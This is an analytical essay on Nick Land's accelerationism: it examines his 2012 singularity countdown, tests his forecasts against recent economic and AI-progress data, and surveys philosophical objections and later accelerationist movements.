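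Land then imagines a price system that becomes able to value itself. It would find the prices that steer the most investment into its own automation and improvement, a result he calls Techonomic Singularity. Twenty years earlier he had given dates, but he now treats it as something for research to "confirm or disconfirm". He explains that this research would be difficult because prices are relative to other prices, include bets on things that may never exist, and alter what they measure. For example, if lenders decide that a company is risky, they charge it more interest, which makes it riskier. He also concedes that explosive processes last only in "the most radically anomalous cases".

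### The countdown to 2012

"Meltdown" begins with a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth in the age of the Renaissance and the first ocean voyages. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or stops having a definite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Land uses the word for the point at which market growth and machine intelligence converge and escape human control. In Land's account, the capture sets the Earth on course for this point centuries before it arrives.

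Land then lists a series of "compression thresholds": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011, followed by three dots. The first gap is 256 years, the next is 128, and each one after that is half as long as the one before, down to a single year. If 1500 is number 0, then

year *n* = 2012 − 512/2ⁿ

The series gets closer to 2012 with each added term but never passes it. *Fanged Noumena*'s editors therefore describe a global circuit due to reach "infinite density" in that year.

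Land does not say what he is measuring. Suppose it is something like the world's computing power and doubles at each threshold. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 256 years.

| Year | Years to the next threshold | Size if each threshold brings a doubling | Size if it doubles every 256 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 1756 | 128 | 2 | 2 |
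| 1884 | 64 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1948 | 32 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1980 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 1996 | 8 | 32 | 3.8 |
| 2004 | 4 | 64 | 3.9 |
| 2008 | 2 | 128 | 4.0 |
| 2010 | 1 | 256 | 4.0 |
| 2011 | ½ | 512 | 4.0 |
| 2012 | – | infinite | 4 |

Under exponential growth, a quantity grows at a speed proportional to its size, and however large it gets, it is finite on every date. In Land's series, the speed is proportional to the *square* of the size, so something twice as big grows four times as fast. The quantity then becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

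Land says that the thresholds follow an "intensive logistic curve", which is puzzling. The number of bacteria in a dish follows a logistic curve, growing almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as the food runs out, and finally leveling off. Each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas each of Land's doublings takes half as long as the one before. Perhaps he meant a series of such curves, with a new technology taking off whenever an old one levels off, but he does not say so.

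The dates seem to come from arithmetic rather than historical research. The gaps between them can halve down to one year without leaving fractions only if the whole span is a power of two. Counting from 1500, spans of 256, 512 and 1,024 years end in 1756, 2012 and 2524. A writer in the 1990s who wanted a round starting date, whole years and a deadline within his readers' lifetimes had to choose 2012. The list ends in dots after 2011 because the next threshold would fall in the middle of that year.

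Nothing became infinite in 2012. Physical quantities never do, so a formula of this kind has to fail before the date it predicts. A financial crisis did strike in 2008, and in 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the present boom in AI. The coincidences are striking, but Land attached no events to his dates, and most years contain something that could be made to fit.

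Land's earlier forecast in "Circuitries" was vaguer but has held up much better. In a passage that Ireland quotes, he gave artificial intelligences "a few decades" to overtake biological ones. That was bold in 1992, and AI's recent results in mathematics make it look like a good forecast.

The best current measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an independent evaluator. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is very fast, but a constant doubling time means exponential growth, which does not become infinite at any date. METR's estimate in early 2025 was about seven months, so the doubling time has roughly halved once. Land's series would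 need it to keep halving. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, and METR measures what individual AI systems can do, not whether the market around them is intelligent.

### The other forecasts

Land's best prediction in "Meltdown" was that connectionist AI would matter more than expert systems. In the early 1990s many commercial AI programs were expert systems, for which people wrote out rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". Connectionists instead trained networks of simple units, which adjusted the connections between them in response to examples. Land called expert systems "caged" and connectionist AI "explosive and opportunistic", and said of the latter that "No one knows what to expect". Today's leading systems are learning networks, and their developers regularly fail to predict what they will do. Land was taking a side in an existing argument,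 and that side proved right, but he was wrong to expect the networks to emerge outside software laboratories.

Land's forecast about nanotechnology has so far not come true. He relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected machines that would build things atom by atom and computers the size of a bacterium. Land thought such machines would dissolve the planet into an intelligent pulp. Manufacturers now make chips with features a few nanometres across, but nobody has built Drexler's general-purpose assembler.

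"Neo-China arrives from the future" is probably the most famous line in "Meltdown" about a real country. In 1997 China's economy was about a ninth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and by 2024 it was nearly two-thirds. The boom was well under way when Land wrote, so he was extending a trend that others could see. He showed more foresight in expecting "neo-mercantilist panic reactions" from Europe and America when their governments were signing trade agreements. Tariffs on Chinese goods are now ordinary policy in Washington. Land also thought that China's special economic zones were dissolving control from above, but the Chinese state still directs credit and disciplines its technology companies.

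d'Ancona adds the passage about a Los Angeles of rotten government, airborne police and private armies, and asks how far-fetched it seems now. It is vivid, but it is a stock cyberpunk setting, and Land gives no date or measure by which it could fail.

Land's claim that machines replace wage labour is central to his case, and the evidence for it is mixed. If machines were already taking over production at a runaway pace, output per hour of human work should be rising very fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), reported that it rose 2.1 per cent over the previous year, a rate at which it would take about 33 years to double. So there was no runaway in the American economy as a whole by the third quarter of 2026. A later one is still possible, because firms often need years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did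 with electric motors.

The division of income fits Land's argument better. International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026), reported that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. Land's argument predicts such a fall, but workers still received almost half of all income, and their share can shrink while employment and wages rise. A company that raised its prices without buying any machines would also lower the share.

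## Whether people can or should speed capitalism up

In his 1990s writing, Land welcomed the replacement of people by machines. He wrote in "Meltdown" that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," and concluded that people should stop defending humanity and let markets run more freely.

Land never settled what "human" covers. In *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, Vincent Lê (2018, printed as "Le") takes the line to mean extinction at the hands of superior machines. "Circuitries" suggests a transformation, since its narrators' "human camouflage" tears away to reveal electronics. Land does not mourn the human in either case. He compares human brains in "Circuitries" to medieval villages, "cramped and parochial places to be", and mocks the complaint that people "are being treated as things".

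### Politics as an immune system

Land's phrase "Human Security System" draws on biology as well as policing, and in "Circuitries" he writes of "terrestrial immuno-politics". A transplant patient's immune system attacks a new kidney as foreign even though the patient needs it, and Land thought that states, families, moral codes and the private self react to machine intelligence in much the same way. In "Meltdown", politics "upgrades paranoia, and tries to get a grip" when markets are already learning to make intelligence, so political action always comes late. Land was already scornful of politics in 1992, when he called it "the last great sentimental indulgence of mankind" in a line reproduced by the blog Torpedo the Ark (2026).

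The medical comparison also supports keeping some defences. Transplant doctors only partly suppress the immune system, because a patient with no defences would soon die of an infection.

Land still holds this view of politics. In their conversation, Lê suggested that communism, fascism and social democracy are all attempts to make the capitalist AI friendly. Land replied that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous".

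In "Machinic Desire", Land called for "ever more uninhibited marketization" of the processes that are breaking up society. To reach this position, he had to change Deleuze and Guattari's theory, in which capitalism loosens people from old ties and then binds them again. Lyddon explains in *notes towards an accelerationist theology* that Land blames the binding on politics. On this view, more market always means more loosening. Compact's *the dialectic of dark enlightenment* adds that Land allows no loosening beyond capital's own.

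But companies also restrict their workers and customers. An employer may forbid its staff to join a competitor, and a phone maker may design its products so that customers who switch lose everything they have bought. Companies do this because it is profitable, so Deleuze and Guattari's version fits the facts better than Land's.

### "Making it with Death"

Deleuze and Guattari warned in 1980 that people who strip away the structures of their lives too suddenly may bring those structures "back down on us heavier than ever". Land thought this caution came from their new view of Nazism, which he attacked in "Making it with Death" with mock instructions for becoming a Nazi. He advises the reader to see conspiracies everywhere, treat every impulse as a decision, revere a leader, and admire peasants "digging the same patch of earth for eternity". None of these steps resembles letting go, and Land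 calls Nazism "the pure politics of effort". He ends the essay with the claim that "revolution is not a duty, but surrender".

This is a shrewd account of how the Nazis wanted people to live, but it leaves out how the regime ended. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. That is close to Deleuze and Guattari's description of a war machine that would "annihilate its own servants" rather than stop.

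Their warning doesn't depend on the example of Nazism. Russia rapidly dismantled its planned economy after 1991. Male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, and within a decade or so a heavy-handed state had returned. Historians dispute how much of this to blame on the pace of reform, but the sequence looks more like what they warned about than like Land's happy surrender to capital.

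### Brassier's objection

Ray Brassier raised the main difficulty at a symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2010. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) quotes his question: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" If capital drives people rather than the other way round, they cannot speed it up by urging it on. And if no human agent survives, nobody is left to carry out the programme.

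Even if capital's growth is fated, an essay urging people to speed it up could be one of the causes of that growth, because capital works through people who invest, invent and persuade each other. The Stoic Chrysippus made a similar point about fate. Some ancient philosophers argued that a sick man who is fated to recover need not call a doctor, and Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover *by* calling one.

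Lê offered Land a version of this answer, saying that people cannot leave the track but can use politics to go faster or slower along it. Land told him "you've got it exactly right" and compared the puzzle to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything and believers must still act. Land conceded that the Calvinists had never explained how both could be true.

Politics still matters if it can change how soon an inevitable outcome arrives, but it can then be used to slow capitalism down as well as speed it up. Suppose machines were certain to displace everyone eventually, and politics could decide only whether this happened in 2060 or 2100. The extra forty years would give a whole generation an ordinary life, which is a good reason to go slowly.

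Land does have grounds for thinking that capitalism is harder to slow down than to speed up. He told Lê that capitalism is basically "the exploitation of the coordination problem". If ten countries would all prefer slower development but one refuses to sign the agreement, that country takes the lead and the others start to drop out. Since slowing down needs nearly every country to cooperate and one defector may be enough to speed things up, an accelerationist has little to do except spoil agreements.

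But Land also believes that agreements have held. Following the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, he describes human societies as mechanisms for fending off capitalism, and he says the Chinese were "stupendously good" at it before foreign powers forced the country open. If so, capital's escape was partly luck, and its victory is less certain than "Meltdown" suggests.

A person can, without contradiction, choose a state in which she can no longer choose anything, as a patient does when she consents to a general anaesthetic. The objection that acceleration would eliminate the agent who wills it is therefore weaker than it first appears. Land has more trouble accounting for agents in the present, because in "Making it with Death" he calls the agent a "sad puppet". If nobody really chooses anything, nobody can choose to surrender, and it is hard to see whom he is addressing.

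Land is plainly addressing somebody. His mock instructions for Nazis include "couching all discourses in the imperative form", yet twenty pages earlier, speaking for Deleuze and Guattari's alternative to psychoanalysis, he tells readers to "Abandon all attachment to the state". His later advice is also inconsistent. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* sums up one phase of it as "Do nothing", while in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land writes that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it".

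That essay praises a younger group, the unconditional accelerationists, who reject both left-wing and right-wing programmes. Xenogothic, using a phrase from Deleuze, describes their aim as making oneself "worthy of the process". They avoid Brassier's objection but give up any claim to affect the process.

### Forecasting and cheering

Lê tends to answer that such objections miss the point. Other academics often ask him "are you for this?", and he told Land that he dismisses the question because a critical philosopher's job, in Kant's tradition, is not to say how he feels. Land agreed, answering "Totally." In his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Lê argues that Land has always sought to attack human narcissism by confronting people with their own death.

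Lê earlier saw Land as less detached. In 2018 he wrote that Land "encourages that we acquiesce to our imminent extinction". Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, reports that Lê wrote most of *Unknown Lands*, his book on Land, in 2017 and 2018, around the time of that earlier reading. Even the Aeon essay calls accelerationism an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", which suggests enthusiasm more than detachment.

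Land often welcomes the acceleration he forecasts, though where he only forecasts it, he should not be read as favouring it. The narrators of "Circuitries" promise to "take all security apart". In conversation with Lê, Land said that he loves Deleuze and Guattari insofar as they are accelerationists, and he went on to judge a world dominated by China a bad outcome for what he calls "capital escapology". Readers can sensibly study the forecast without the enthusiasm, although Land himself expresses both.

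### Winning and being right

Even if capital will outcompete people, it doesn't follow that it should. Rats that reach a remote island by ship often wipe out the ground-nesting birds, but that is no reason to bring more rats.

In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic in the online journal Triple Ampersand, the philosopher Reza Negarestani writes that saying one thing will outcompete another uses "a selection predicate", which is "not a justification". Winning also does not show why the winner won, since a company may survive because it is run cleverly or because its chairman is friends with a government minister.

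Land argues that if everything people want leads through Pythia, his name for an imagined oracle-like superintelligence, then Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but that doesn't mean oxygen is what he really wants.

Land could say that any standard by which people condemn the machines is a human standard, and therefore parochial. But his preference for intelligence over people is also a human one, and being hostile to humans gives it no extra authority. The attack on human narcissism doesn't require anyone to speed capitalism up either, since a similar lesson follows from events that need no human help. According to Le, Brassier draws it from astronomy: the solar system will eventually perish, which is enough to show that the universe does not revolve around us.

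Negarestani calls himself an inhumanist too. He thinks that to be human is to give reasons, accept correction and revise one's idea of oneself, including one's idea of what a human is. A machine that could do this would be entitled to join in, and people would owe it recognition and should not treat it as a tool. He objects to any power that nobody can question, and he wants institutions that can review their decisions and repair the damage.

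In his 2017 essay, Land argues mainly that events speed up until institutions can no longer decide anything before the next thing happens: "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." This is a serious worry about AI, but he overstates it. In the spring of 2020, governments shut down much of the world economy within a few weeks, against the wishes of many investors.

A harder problem for Negarestani is how careful institutions would survive competition with careless ones. In the Triple Ampersand essay, he answers that people design the conditions under which rivals compete. That is true within a national market, where a government can make every firm obey the same safety rules. Governments would need a treaty to set common rules for themselves, which brings back the coordination problem.

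### Acceleration for the left, and for everybody

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" in 2013, partly out of disappointment with protests such as Occupy London. Fillip's *speed trials*, an interview with Williams and others, discusses why so many people had mobilised and changed nothing. Srnicek and Williams thought the left should stop retreating into small local alternatives. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (2014) quotes their aim of unleashing the "latent productive forces" that capitalism holds back. One of their models was Salvador Allende's Chile, where in the early 1970s the government began linking factories by telex so that planners could follow production day by day.

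Land had attacked a gloomier part of the anti-capitalist left six years earlier, in "Critique of Transcendental Miserablism" (2007). Communists used to promise that they would outproduce the West. Their successors, Land complained, admitted that capitalism would always produce more, then decided that growth was bad anyway. He mocked their reasoning as a syllogism: time is on capitalism's side, capitalism makes me sad, therefore time is evil. Srnicek and Williams also disliked this gloom and were trying to recover the communists' earlier confidence. But they still had to answer Land's other argument, that without competition nothing drives an economy to change.

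Land replied in 2017 that anti-capitalist acceleration is impossible, because anything that can "consistently" keep acceleration going "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes his claim true by definition. The US government paid for the beginnings of the internet, and the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. If those count as capital, Land cannot be wrong, but his theory no longer gives anyone a reason to deregulate markets. If they don't count, something besides capital can speed technology up. His case is better if the claim is only about consistent acceleration, since the Soviet economy was stagnating within a generation of Sputnik.

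Left accelerationism did not last as a movement. By 2017, Land thought it had dissolved back into ordinary socialism. e-flux (2025) blames the movement's decline on its uncritical love of technology, which inverted the technophobia it had objected to. Fillip's *decapitalism left scarcity and the state* criticizes Srnicek and Williams for complaining about consumer gadgets without noting how differently capitalism treats the people who make them and the people who buy them.

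The version of accelerationism that prospered came from investors. In 2022 two pseudonymous Twitter users coined "effective accelerationism" for the view that market competition and new technology can solve practically any problem. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed in 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. Andreessen borrowed Land's idea that technology and capital form a self-reinforcing machine, but disagreed about whether it serves people. He writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is. It serves us", whereas for Land, mankind is capital's "temporary host, not its master".

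History gives Andreessen's optimism considerable support. Companies have mostly grown rich by selling people things they wanted, from antibiotics to washing machines. But people need money to buy those things, and most of them get it from wages. If machines did nearly all the work, the market would serve whoever owned the machines. To keep it serving everybody, governments would have to spread the ownership or the income, which is the kind of interference accelerationists want less of. Land at least saw that capitalism, if it runs on its own, need not keep benefiting people.

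### Land in San Francisco

*Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a New Yorker report, describes a gathering of about a hundred people in a San Francisco mansion early in 2026 to welcome Land, who had not appeared in public in the United States for ten years. The founder of the image-generating company Midjourney hosted, and a hedge fund that uses AI to make its trades had paid for the flight. Land had visited the fund and especially liked its chief data officer, who was working hard to automate his own job. He called the AI boom "holy, holy, holy capitalism".

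Wolf Tivy, who organised the party, founded Palladium, according to VICE's account. The magazine's attitude to Land is more guarded than the party suggests. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls him accelerationism's sharpest thinker but seeks a moral outlook "that doesn't abandon our own agency".

Land's politics had moved far by the time he shared the stage with Curtis Yarvin, the blogger behind "sovereign property". In his earliest essays, Land wanted women to lead a violent revolution against capitalism, which he thought kept poor workers behind borders as apartheid did. By 1993, according to Lê's Aeon essay, he was coming to see technological capitalism as a better weapon against human self-importance than any insurrection. He moved to Shanghai in the early 2000s and wrote in praise of the war on terror. In "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) he took up Yarvin's proposal that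 companies should own and run states, with residents as customers.

Land had listed reverence for a leader among the marks of Nazism, but he now wanted chief executives as sovereigns. He argues that the goal is the same. He told Lê that a proper system of sovereign property would release "untrammeled capitalist dynamics" throughout society, whereas democracies confine them. But an owner whom nobody can remove may also decide to stop innovation. Land admits this about the Chinese Communist Party, which he thinks already holds this kind of property and could "just tear the whole thing down" whenever it liked.

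Land's change on race is harder to explain as a new means to the same end. He once hoped that trade and migration would dissolve races and nations, but "The Dark Enlightenment" attacks belief in racial equality as a religious dogma. Le argues that Land is objecting to the dogmatism, not claiming that races are unequal.

Land still holds human attachments in contempt. When the musician Grimes asked him whether people could steer the machines towards human ends or whether AI would eat the universe, she said she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful", but he gave her no reason to agree.
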